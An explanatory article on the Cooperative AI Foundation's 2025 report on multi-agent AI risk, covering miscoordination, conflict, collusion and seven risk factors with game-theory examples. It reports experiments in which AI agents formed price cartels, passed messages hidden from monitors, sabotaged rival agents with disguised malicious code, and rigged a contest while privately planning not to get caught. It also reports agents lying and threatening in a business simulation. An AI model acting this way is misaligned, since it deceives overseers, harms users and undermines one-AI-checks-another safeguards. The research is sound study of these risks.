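# "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI": the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report

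## The report, its authors and how it classifies risks

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that interact and may adapt to one another. An agent is an AI system that pursues goals with some independence. For example, it may place orders, write and run code or negotiate a price, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Most research on AI safety has looked at one system at a time, often with a single human user in mind. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) is a 96-page survey of what can go wrong when there are many agents, even if each is safe on its own. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) published it on 19 February 2025 as its first technical report.

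The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) supports research into how AI can help people do better collectively when each also has their own interests, according to its *Cooperative AI and Governance*. CAIF gave the reason for the survey in its announcement, *New Report*: research and policy discussion dealt mostly with single agents or less advanced systems. It wanted to lay a foundation for further research and give policymakers something to work from.

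The project began in 2023 with preliminary talks between CAIF researchers and members of the British government's AI safety task force, which later became the AI Security Institute. That year CAIF also held a hackathon with Apart Research, which runs short AI safety research contests, to collect demonstrations of multi-agent failure. *Multi-Agent Safety Hackathon Hub at EPFL*, Lausanne AI Alignment's notice for one local site, describes a 48-hour event and a chance of co-authorship for entrants whose demonstrations fitted the final report. Some of the report's case studies started at the hackathon.

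Lewis Hammond, the lead author, was then finishing a doctorate at Oxford and serving as CAIF's research director. In December 2023, he presented a classification close to the final one in a short talk, also titled *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2023). The talk listed eight risk factors. The report lists seven and covers the eighth, problems with training data, mainly under selection pressures.

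The report has 44 authors, though secondary accounts sometimes say "50+". They are listed in order of contribution: Hammond, six organisers, twelve major contributors, twelve minor contributors and thirteen advisers. Individual researchers led particular sections, and all but one of the advisers advised on only some of them. Authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim, so the number of authors is better evidence of wide consultation than of agreement.

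### Common interests and mixed motives

The classification uses terms from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In a common-interest setting, all agents rank the possible outcomes identically, as members of a team that wins or loses together do. Two agents competing for a prize only one can win have opposed interests even though they want the same thing, because each prefers the outcome in which it wins.

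Most situations are mixed-motive, meaning the agents' interests partly overlap and partly clash. Suppose two AI agents, A and B, manage irrigation for neighbouring farms that share a well. Each can limit its pumping or pump freely. The table shows the profit for each farm, A's first.

| | B holds back | B pumps freely |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A pumps freely | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

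Whatever B does, A's farm earns one unit more if A pumps freely (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). The same holds for B. So both pump freely, and each farm earns 1 when each could have earned 3.

The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which no agent can gain without another losing. The outcome 1, 1 is not on it, since moving to 3, 3 would help both farms. The other three outcomes are on it, even the unfair 4, 0. The frontier excludes wasteful outcomes but doesn't take into account how payoffs are divided.

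In a constant-sum setting, the payoffs always add up to the same total, as when two agents divide a fixed amount of money. Every outcome is then on the Pareto frontier, so the agents cannot miss out on a joint gain. Such settings are rarer than the fame of chess- and Go-playing programs might suggest. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) considered the 144 distinct games that two players with two options each can face when only the ranking of outcomes matters. In all but a small share of these games, the players have some interests in common. Pure opposition is even rarer with three players, because two of them can usually gain by working together against the third.

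### The argument for looking beyond the single agent

The report's central argument has four premises: people and organisations will deploy advanced agents widely, including where the stakes are high; those agents will interact; some of the resulting harms do not occur with one agent; and work on making single agents safe will not necessarily prevent those harms.

The first half of this is hard to dispute. In early 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation could already point to groups of agents that traded million-dollar assets or recommended actions to commanders in battle, and it expected competitive advantage to drive further adoption. Wider adoption makes interaction almost certain, since an assistant that buys or bargains for one person will eventually meet an assistant doing the same for another.

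The argument depends more on the third premise. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates it with a toy model. Several agents each increase some measurable quantity, agent *i* by αᵢ, because increasing it serves their goals up to a threshold *a*. Past *a*, further increases do harm. Every αᵢ is smaller than *a*, but their sum is larger. If the threshold is 10 and each agent adds 4, one or two agents do good, but a third brings the total to 12, and the agents damage their own goals. None of them is malicious, and testing any one in isolation would reveal nothing wrong.

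The shared well illustrates the fourth premise. The authors call an AI system aligned if it acts on the values and preferences of its principal. Both irrigation agents do that, and the farms still end up at 1, 1. Aligning either agent more closely with its own farmer would not change this outcome, but a binding agreement or a limit on pumping could. The authors make the stronger claim that capable, aligned agents can produce arbitrarily bad results no matter how similar their objectives are. They also grant that there is less faithful agents can do when their principals are bitterly at odds.

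Overused wells, arms races and cartels are old problems, and a sceptic could object that AI merely changes the players. Hammond conceded in the 2023 talk that these risks are not unique to AI, but argued that AI often changes their form. The report's reasons are that software agents are easy to copy, act faster than people and can exchange far more information. How much difference this makes is an empirical question. The argument requires only that *some* harms be peculiar to groups of agents, and does not establish how many there are or how serious they are. The report treats the likelihood and severity of multi-agent risks as not yet measured.

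For the same reason, the report excludes any risk, however serious, that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, such as the problem of aligning one agent with its principal. Dafoe and colleagues had made a similar distinction between "vertical" problems, where a human has authority over a machine, and "horizontal" problems among several principals whose preferences all count.

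The line between multi-agent and single-agent risks is not always sharp. In one of the report's experiments, a language model manipulates a second model that is marking its work. A reader might equally class this as the familiar single-agent problem of a system gaming a flawed score. The case for including it is stronger because the manipulation disappeared when the researchers told the first model that a human would do the marking.

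The report also leaves out almost all the benefits of multi-agent systems, including greater robustness, a wider spread of AI's gains and possible new methods for making single agents safe. The authors acknowledge this omission. The report therefore can't be used to judge whether such systems are worth building.

### Two questions and three failure modes

The authors sort bad outcomes by asking whether we want the agents to cooperate and, if so, how far their objectives overlap.

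| Do we want cooperation? | How far do the objectives overlap? | Failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Identical | Miscoordination |
| Yes | Partly | Conflict |
| Yes | Not at all (constant-sum) | None |
| No | Any degree | Collusion |

The report calls a failure to cooperate "miscoordination" when the agents share a goal and "conflict" when their goals differ. "Conflict" is broader here than in ordinary speech and includes both war and the overused well. The authors chose it over "cooperation failure", which would have been hard to tell apart from "miscoordination". The constant-sum row is empty because agents in those settings have no joint gains to miss.

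Collusion is cooperation that somebody else has reason not to want, as when pricing programs keep prices high at the customers' expense. Agents can collude whether or not their goals are identical. The label depends on whose wishes count in the first column. Sellers would see a successful cartel as good cooperation, so two observers can agree on every fact about the agents' behaviour and still disagree about whether anything has failed.

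The seven risk factors are mechanisms that can lead to these failures: information asymmetries (some agents know things others do not), network effects (the pattern of connections between agents affects what spreads), selection pressures (training and competition favour some behaviours over others), destabilising dynamics (agents reacting to one another create feedback loops), commitment and trust (agents cannot make credible promises, or they use credible commitments to threaten others), emergent agency (a group acquires goals or capabilities that no member has) and multi-agent security (many connected agents create new routes of attack). Each factor can contribute to more than one failure mode. Information asymmetries, for example, can cause coordination failures between agents with shared goals or conflict between rivals. Factors can also combine. In an example Hammond gave, an information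 asymmetry starts a conflict, destabilising dynamics escalate it, and a truce fails because neither side can credibly commit to keeping it.

The report describes its seven risk factors as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. They are useful as a checklist but not for tallying incidents, because one incident may involve several factors and the list may be missing others. The three failure modes cover only agents that competently pursue their objectives. The report discusses harms that come from incompetence or vulnerability under the risk factors instead.

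### What earlier work had covered

Few of the report's ideas were new in 2025. The report names Manheim's paper as its closest predecessor. That paper describes five ways for several agents to fail. In two of them, which need no malice, the agents jointly push a system into a state that at least one of them did not foresee, or they fail to coordinate. In the other three, one agent exploits the flaws in another's model, tampers with its inputs or hijacks its goals. All five arise because agents optimise hard against an imperfect model of the world and of each other. The report describes this approach as helpful but too narrow to capture every risk factor. It does not fit the example of the well easily, because both agents there may understand the situation perfectly.

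Dafoe and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2025 report, likewise divided situations into common-interest, mixed-motive and purely conflicting ones, a distinction they took from decades of social science. They focused mainly on the abilities that cooperation requires: understanding others, communicating, making commitments and building institutions. They discussed collusion as a possible downside of progress in these abilities, but hypothesized that large and widely shared gains tend to be good on balance. The 2025 report gives collusion the same standing as failures to cooperate.

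Two further research agendas from 2020 addressed more extreme outcomes. Jesse Clifton, who later helped to organise the report, wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, which sought technical and governance measures to avoid conflict between AI systems powerful enough to transform society. It focused more on laying out promising research than on explaining the risks. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examined 29 research directions for their potential to reduce the risk of human extinction. They arranged these by the number of people delegating and the number of AI systems they delegate to, from one of each to many of each.

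The report adds to this earlier work by making collusion a main category and by drawing on ideas from security and from the study of complex systems (how cascades and sudden shifts arise from many interacting parts). It also tends to focus on specific mechanisms at a smaller scale than extinction. Much of its originality lies in bringing these together.

### Thirteen case studies

The report includes 13 numbered case studies to keep the discussion from being purely hypothetical. Three describe historical events, seven summarise earlier research, and three are new experiments that the authors ran where they couldn't find a suitable event or existing result. The case studies therefore illustrate mechanisms the authors already had in mind. They can show that such a mechanism is possible, but not how often it occurs.

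The historical cases are algorithmic pricing at German petrol stations, the 2010 stock market "flash crash", and automated weapons, chiefly the Soviet system for launching a nuclear strike if the leadership were incapacitated. None of these involved advanced AI agents. The seven research cases are closer to the report's subject, with language models that govern simulated countries, share simulated fisheries or pass hidden messages, but they are experiments and simulations. No case study documents harm from advanced AI agents interacting in real use, which is consistent with the authors' statement that most of the risks had not yet emerged.

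The new experiments are small and used models that were no longer at the frontier when the report came out. In the first, two copies of GPT-3.5, one trained on American driving rules and one on Indian rules, had to clear a path for an ambulance in 40 simulated encounters. The authors warn that such a simple set-up may not reflect real driving. Another experiment measured how many facts remained after GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles. In the marking experiment, researchers trained the small model Llama 2 7B Chat on 120 synthetic documents that mentioned how to manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews for a scorer.

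The case studies are spread unevenly across the report's categories. According to the overview, five illustrate conflict, two collusion and one miscoordination. The other five, including the flash crash, illustrate risk factors but do not belong to any failure mode. Emergent agency is the only risk factor whose section contains no case study, though the overview lists two from other sections under it, one on German petrol stations and one on an experiment in which an attacker splits a harmful task between two models.

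## Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The report's first five case studies illustrate its three failure modes, and a small payoff table is enough to show how each one works.

### Miscoordination

Two self-driving cars, A and B, meet on a narrow road. If both keep left, or both keep right, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise they block each other and each gets 0.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
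|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The cars rank the outcomes identically, so the best result is clear. Hammond and colleagues define miscoordination as falling short of that result despite a shared goal. The cars can fail because there are two equally good ways to succeed. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can have a strategy that guarantees a certain payoff against any opponent. Here the most a car can guarantee is an average of 0.5, by choosing a side at random. A car that always keeps left scores 1 with a partner that keeps left and 0 with one that keeps right, so it may do well in tests and still fail with an unfamiliar partner.

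In the report's ambulance experiment, the American-trained model had learned to pull over to the right and the Indian-trained model to the left. A third model, GPT-4 Vision, described each simulated scene to both models in words, and each model then chose an action, such as moving to the right lane. Their choices blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for two GPT-3.5 models without this training. The experiment shows that two agents can each follow their own rules and still fail together. However, the 77.5% failure rate doesn't estimate how often this would happen on a real road, because the test was far simpler than real driving and the researchers had built in the clash by teaching the models opposite habits.

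Agents can avoid miscoordination by communicating. One announces what it will do and the rest follow. Because they share a goal, none of them has a reason to lie or deviate. This fails when there is no time to talk, when privacy prevents it, or when the agents associate the same words with different actions. For such cases, the report suggests conventions that designers impose or agents develop themselves. It also suggests training agents to predict one another, which may be easier when they share an underlying model.

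### Conflict

The Prisoner's Dilemma is named after a story about two suspects who must each decide whether to betray the other. It has the same structure as the shared well, but the reward for exploiting a cooperative partner is larger.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

For the same reason as before, both agents defect and get 1 each. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome of a mixed-motive setting that lies off the Pareto frontier, and in this table that is only mutual defection. Talking helps these agents less than it helped the drivers, because each would gain by promising to cooperate and then defecting.

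Extortion is a hard case for this definition. Suppose A threatens to sabotage B's systems unless B cooperates while A defects. If B gives in, the outcome is 5, 0, which is on the Pareto frontier, like the 4, 0 outcome at the well. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, harming both, the outcome is conflict. Successful extortion therefore need not count as conflict, although "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" lists coercion and extortion as instances of it. A more believable threat makes B more likely to give in, and so reduces conflict by this measure.

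The definition counts extortion as conflict only when it is wasteful. Many real cases are, because A spends effort on breaking in and B on defence, and both would be better off if B simply handed over the money. Extortion without such waste is still on the Pareto frontier, so the definition excludes it. Adding up the payoffs would identify the extortion in this table as worse, because 5 + 0 is less than 3 + 3, but a sum requires a common scale for different agents' gains, which the Pareto frontier does not. The report lists theories of fair bargaining among its remedies, so fairness enters in the choice between efficient outcomes rather than in the definition of conflict.

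The same gap appears in experiments on shared resources. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each group consists of five agents running the same model, as *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes. In the fishery, the stock left after each month's catch doubles, up to 100 tons. Starting from 100 tons, the five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If they take more, the stock shrinks and may collapse before the 12-month simulation ends.

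Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, and the best kept the resource alive in fewer than 54% of runs. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), a later study of agents with unequal power over a shared pool, attributes most failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of taking too much. These results describe models from 2024 and measure survival, which concerns waste. *Kant-Q* (2026) also measures fairness. In one version of its experiment, simple learning programs were trained on the same fishery and rewarded for the group's total catch. The lake survived, and the agents caught 113 tons each on average, close to the 120 each would get by always taking an equal, sustainable share. The report's definition would treat this outcome as very nearly a success, even though the equality score was only 0.70, where 1 means equal catches.

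The report's most alarming example of conflict is a 2024 war game by Rivera and colleagues, in which AI agents controlled eight simulated nations. All five language models tested showed some form of escalation, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. An arms race fits the definition of conflict well when it leaves both sides poorer and no safer. But an aggressive move does not by itself show that the outcome was wasteful, and a simulated war has none of the consequences that restrain real governments. "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" also notes that sufficiently robust AI advisers might avoid some human errors of judgement in a crisis.

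Remedies for conflict change what agents gain from cooperating or what they can believe about each other. A system's designer can reward agents for cooperating, or the agents can reward one another. In early 2025, these methods worked only for fairly simple learning agents. Credible commitments, which are binding promises that others believe, would let both players in the table safely reach the 3, 3 outcome.

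Groups can also govern themselves. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) extends GovSim by letting agents write and vote on their own laws, including laws that fine overfishing or expel members. When fish were plentiful, lawmaking raised the share of runs in which the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the catch could not feed all five agents. The agents drafted laws that would have saved the group, some by removing members, but voted those laws down.

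A more philosophical proposal relies on similarity. An agent facing a copy of itself might reason that its partner will choose as it does, so cooperating would give each of them 3 and defecting would give each of them 1. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments by the AI company Anthropic on its own Claude models. The agents did choose alike in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but they all defected at the same time, even though they could communicate.

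### Collusion

Now suppose A and B are sellers. Cooperating means keeping prices high, and defecting means undercutting the other. The sellers' payoffs are the same as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but their choices also affect customers.

| | Seller A | Seller B | Customers, compared with low prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both price low | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both price high | 3 | 3 | −8 |

High prices gain the sellers a total of 4 and cost the customers 8, so we now want the outcome 1, 1. That outcome was a failure when we wanted A and B to cooperate, though the agents' incentives are the same in both cases.

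Hammond and colleagues define collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Unlike collusion in the usual sense, it need not be secret, and it need not be illegal, as ordinary collusion often is. Nor does it require intent, which would be hard to establish for a simple pricing program. Agents with no reason to compete can also collude. For example, an AI system asked to check another's work might help the other system hide its mistakes from the people who requested the check. Several proposed methods for making AI safe depend on one system checking another, so such collusion could defeat them.

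The best-known real case is that of German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. According to the report, margins over wholesale prices rose by 28% in markets with two stations and 9% in markets with any competition. Both figures come from the 2020 version of a study by Assad and colleagues. They consider this strong evidence that the algorithms learned to collude. The higher margins are certainly evidence of harm to drivers, but they measure collusion only indirectly and do not show how the programs arrived at higher prices.

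Researchers can watch collusion develop between language models. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a simulated market, gave them identical wholesale costs and had each maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without any direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

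Anthropic describes the second result as collusion too. Matching prices alone don't establish that, because fierce competition also drives sellers with equal costs to the same price, close to cost. The gap between price and cost would distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic gives no figure for it. The agreements in the private channel are much clearer evidence of collusion. They also show that sellers can form a cartel when each is told only to maximise its own profit.

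Detecting collusion is one remedy, but it has to lead to action. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which two firms run by language models chose how much of several goods to produce. The firms could collude by dividing the goods between them. The researchers compared no regulation, a ban on collusion in the agents' instructions, and a published set of rules with enforced penalties. In the condition with enforced penalties, software checked public market results for signs of coordination and applied the penalties, without directly altering the firms' decisions.

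Across 90 runs per condition, severe collusion fell from 50% without regulation to 5.6% with enforced penalties. The written ban did not reliably reduce it. The system had only two firms to monitor, which is easier than a real regulator's task. Still, the comparison suggests that telling agents not to collude is a weak safeguard when collusion is profitable.

A regulator can also change the market itself, for instance by adjusting the tick size, the smallest step by which a price can move. The report's section on collusion recommends a larger tick to hinder collusion, but its section on governance suggests a smaller one. Both cite Cartea, Chang and Penalva's *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets* (2022), which found that a large tick obstructs competition, so the recommendation of a larger tick contradicts the paper cited for it.

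Larger price increments can help sellers. Suppose two sellers with a cost of 10 compete for one sale and split it if their prices tie. With increments of 1, both can charge 12 and earn 1 each. A seller who undercuts to 11 wins the whole sale but still earns only 1, so neither has a reason to change price. At 13, a seller would earn more by undercutting, so 12 is the highest stable price. With increments of 0.1, the highest stable price is 10.2.

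Cartea and colleagues use a more elaborate model, of a financial market, but its range of stable prices also narrows towards the competitive price as the tick shrinks. A smaller tick makes prices above the competitive level more likely, but limits how much sellers can gain from them. It also slows the algorithms' progress towards a stable price. The limit on gains does not hold for Q-learning, a common method in which programs estimate the value of each action from experience. Q-learning programs often charged more than even the most profitable stable price. The report's second recommendation is therefore a step in the right direction, but a smaller tick does more to reduce the damage from collusion than to prevent it.

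### Does greater capability help?

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They warn that conflict and collusion, where the agents' objectives clash with the result we want, may get worse. An agent that is better at pursuing its own goal may also be better at exploiting a rival or sustaining a cartel.

Anthropic tested coordination by having swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. The agents each had a virtual machine and shared a discussion forum and a code repository. Some swarms formed their own teams, some received set roles and others took orders from a designated chief executive. These arrangements made little difference, and all the games were bad.

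The models did differ in how they worked together. In swarms of 80, agents running the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few made it into the final version because the changes often clashed. Agents running the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because they stayed out of one another's files. Only agents running Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, had a high acceptance rate while actually sharing code. Miscoordination became less common, as the report predicted, but for Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview this was mostly because the agents avoided situations that required coordination.

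The agents' similarity also caused problems. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate branches of the code the same name. Unlike the drivers, who needed to make the same choice, these agents needed to choose different names.

The evidence on collusion is thin but consistent with the report's warning. Motwani and colleagues found in 2024 that more powerful language models were better at passing messages hidden from a monitor.

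The evidence on conflict is mixed. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that larger closed models (those whose developers keep the underlying files private) preserved GovSim's resources more often, the reverse of what the report warned of. A separate replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, reproduced the original findings about model scale. But *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites other experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation and capable models failed to coordinate even when they gave up nothing by doing so.

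Anthropic also studied agents with contradictory goals. It gave three copies of the same model access to one server and told each to rewrite the server's program in a different language. At first, none knew about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

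There were 120 runs per model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, ended in a truce. Agents that made peace often removed their malicious code, explained the misunderstanding and asked for a human to step in.

These final outcomes contradict the warning about capability, but the events leading up to them partly support it. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concluded that a model's willingness to cooperate is separate from its other abilities, and that more capable models can use force more quickly. The newer models differ from the older ones in their training, so the comparison cannot show whether greater capability produced the truces.

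Some of the settlements were unfair. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest to decide which programming language performed best. One agent, assigned Rust, looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself in its private reasoning not to get caught. Rust won, the other two agents gave up the task their users had set them, and the fighting stopped.

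## The seven risk factors

In Anthropic's experiment with three programming languages, the agent assigned Rust did not disclose why it proposed particular tests. Hammond and colleagues describe such a gap in knowledge as one of seven risk factors.

### Information asymmetries

An information asymmetry exists when agents have different information relevant to a joint decision. Suppose a buyer values a good at 100. The seller's cost is equally likely to be 20 or 80, and only the seller knows which. The buyer makes a single offer, and the seller accepts any price that covers the cost. An offer of 80 always succeeds and earns the buyer 20. An offer of 20 succeeds half the time and earns 80 when it does, or 40 on average. So the buyer offers 20, and the trade fails half the time, even though a price between 80 and 100 would have benefited both sides.

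A more intelligent buyer would make the same calculation and the same offer. Offering 80 would be worthwhile only if the chance of a low cost fell below one in four. The seller can't solve the problem by announcing the cost, because a seller with a cost of 20 would gain by claiming 80. But a seller who could prove a cost of 80 might get an offer of 85, and both would gain. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI agents may find it easier than people do to provide such proof, since others could in principle inspect their code.

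Private information also gives agents a reason to mislead. One of the report's case studies describes a trading program that researchers trained only to maximise profit. It learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other traders about the state of the market.

Agents with a shared goal can still fail to pool what they know. In 2026 Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss and vote on two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent showed that the other was better. Over 400 trials per model, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so 17 to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups had trouble sharing the facts and giving them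 enough weight rather than reasoning from them.

Greater capability therefore seems to help when agents want to inform one another, but it doesn't help the buyer. Making agents more trusting is not a simple fix either. In a related Anthropic test, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

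### Network effects

The pattern of connections between agents can produce results that tests of each agent alone would miss. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with news articles that pass through a chain of AI editors. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote the articles repeatedly in different styles, such as humorous or aimed at teenagers, and a fresh copy of the model answered the questions after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

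If every rewrite destroyed the same share of what remained, that share would be about 6% (96% × 0.94⁸ ≈ 59%). An editor might tolerate a 6% loss in one article without realising that eight such losses compound to almost 40%.

The title of this case study also mentions bias, which the questions did not measure, and the scoring treats a missing fact the same as a false one. The experiment may not need several agents either. One model that rewrote its own work eight times might do just as badly, and the report is supposed to exclude single-agent risks.

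Similarity between agents is a more distinctive danger. Suppose three agents check a document and each misses 10% of the errors. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss a given error 0.1% of the time. If they are copies with the same blind spots, they all miss it 10% of the time, so the second and third checks add nothing. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to underlie many agents, because training a leading model is so expensive.

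Anthropic saw something like this when it asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Agents built on different models might also have rushed for a scarce resource, so the agents' similarity may not fully explain the result. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all run the same model.

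### Selection pressures

Training reinforces some behaviours, and developers and users then keep the agents that perform best. If an agent succeeds by doing better than its rivals, these selection pressures can favour deceit or aggression even though nobody asked for either.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether cooperation could survive selection. Twelve agents running the same model each started with 10 units of a resource. In each round, one member of a pair could give up some units, and the other received twice as many. No two agents met more than once, but donors could see how the recipient had treated its previous partner. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading those of the survivors. The researchers repeated this for ten generations. Universal generosity would make everyone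 much richer, but an agent that gives less than its peers has a better chance of surviving.

Average wealth rose over the generations only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 1.5 Flash came second in final resources and GPT-4o last. The 2025 report misstates these results as cooperation rates, which Vallinder and Hughes did not measure, and puts GPT-4 ahead of Gemini. It gives rates of 80 to 90% for Claude, about 70% and falling for GPT-4, and often below 60% for Gemini. Cooperation took hold in only three of Claude's five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50 to 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44 and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation needs a minimum level of initial generosity, but five runs are too few to establish one.

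It is also unclear how much of the change selection caused. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Each model's own tendencies may therefore have mattered as much as which agents survived.

These models are now old, and newer evidence concerns training itself. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude lied, joined cartels, threatened rivals and withheld refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition, after Anthropic had trained it to resist adversarial agents. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to this training combined with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out for Opus 4.8. Removing the suspected cause is a better test than comparing different companies' models, but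 leaving both out at once does not show which was responsible.

### Destabilising dynamics

Agents that react to one another can create a feedback loop, in which each reaction provokes a larger one. In 2011 two sellers on Amazon, profnath and bordeebook, used simple programs to price new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* quotes the biologist Michael Eisen, who worked out the pattern. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and several hours later bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

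Each daily round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. When Eisen's laboratory came across the book, the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, according to Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011), while used ones started at $35.54. Ten more rounds would multiply the higher price by about 10.8, to $23.7 million. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when profnath noticed, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011).

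Sellers commonly price slightly below a rival or somewhere above one. The prices here grew exponentially because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1. Given profnath's rule, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17% would eventually have driven prices just as high. The harm was trivial because nobody had to buy the book and the programs reacted only once a day.

Financial programs react much faster. On 6 May 2010, American shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes in the "flash crash". US regulators traced it to a trader who wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index. The trader's program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next was 900, and the target doubled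 if volume did.

High volume did not mean many willing buyers. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, largely with one another, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. A program that sets its selling rate by volume sells faster in response, which can set off more trading.

The cause remains disputed. CME Group (2010), which ran the futures market, answered that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume, which is a reason to doubt that one order explains the whole crash. It also said that they were less than 9% of the volume while the program was selling, but this is a weak defence because the program's own rule kept its share near 9%. Hammond and colleagues cite later studies that found high-frequency trading made the crash worse but did not cause it.

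### Commitment and trust

An agent makes a commitment when it binds itself to a course of action, so that backing out is impossible or carries a penalty. Without this ability, agents may miss out on deals that would benefit all of them. Some historians believe that Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it feared Russia's growing strength and Russia couldn't guarantee that it would not use that strength later. AI agents might be able to make commitments that people can't, such as promising to erase confidential information from memory after using it.

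The same power makes threats believable. Suppose A demands 5 from B and threatens an attack in which B would lose 10 and A would lose 1. If B refuses, A only loses by attacking, so B can reasonably ignore the threat. If A can bind itself to attack, B must choose between losing 5 and losing 10, so it gives in. A promise works the same way, because it also rules out an option the agent would later prefer. Ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, depends on both a threat and a promise, because victims are more likely to pay if they trust the criminal to restore the data.

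Hammond and colleagues use the Soviet Perimeter system to show the danger of binding commitments. Perimeter was meant to guarantee a nuclear response even if an enemy destroyed the Soviet leadership before it could order one, and so to remove the advantage of striking first. But a response that an enemy can't prevent is also hard for its owner to stop after a false alarm. Human intervention makes a mistake less likely to be fatal, but it can make the threat less credible, so governments that rely on such threats have a reason to leave people out of the decision. Two rivals may also race to commit first, and if both commit, neither can back down.

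The same case study describes an American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to overrule the system but trusted it. The incident is good evidence that human supervision can fail, but it has little to do with commitment, because nobody was using the system to make a promise or a threat.

### Emergent agency

An emergent capability is one that a group has but none of its members has, such as a termite colony's ability to build a mound. Hammond and colleagues also count the colony as having an emergent goal if treating it as though it wanted a mound helps to predict what it will do. A group may have a new capability without a new goal, or the reverse. For instance, the moderation programs on a social network might together push users towards certain political views, although each one's only task is to filter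 posts or hold people's attention.

Neither is the same as accumulation, where a group does more of what each agent could already do. For example, ten agents that each sort 100 letters an hour can sort 1,000 between them.

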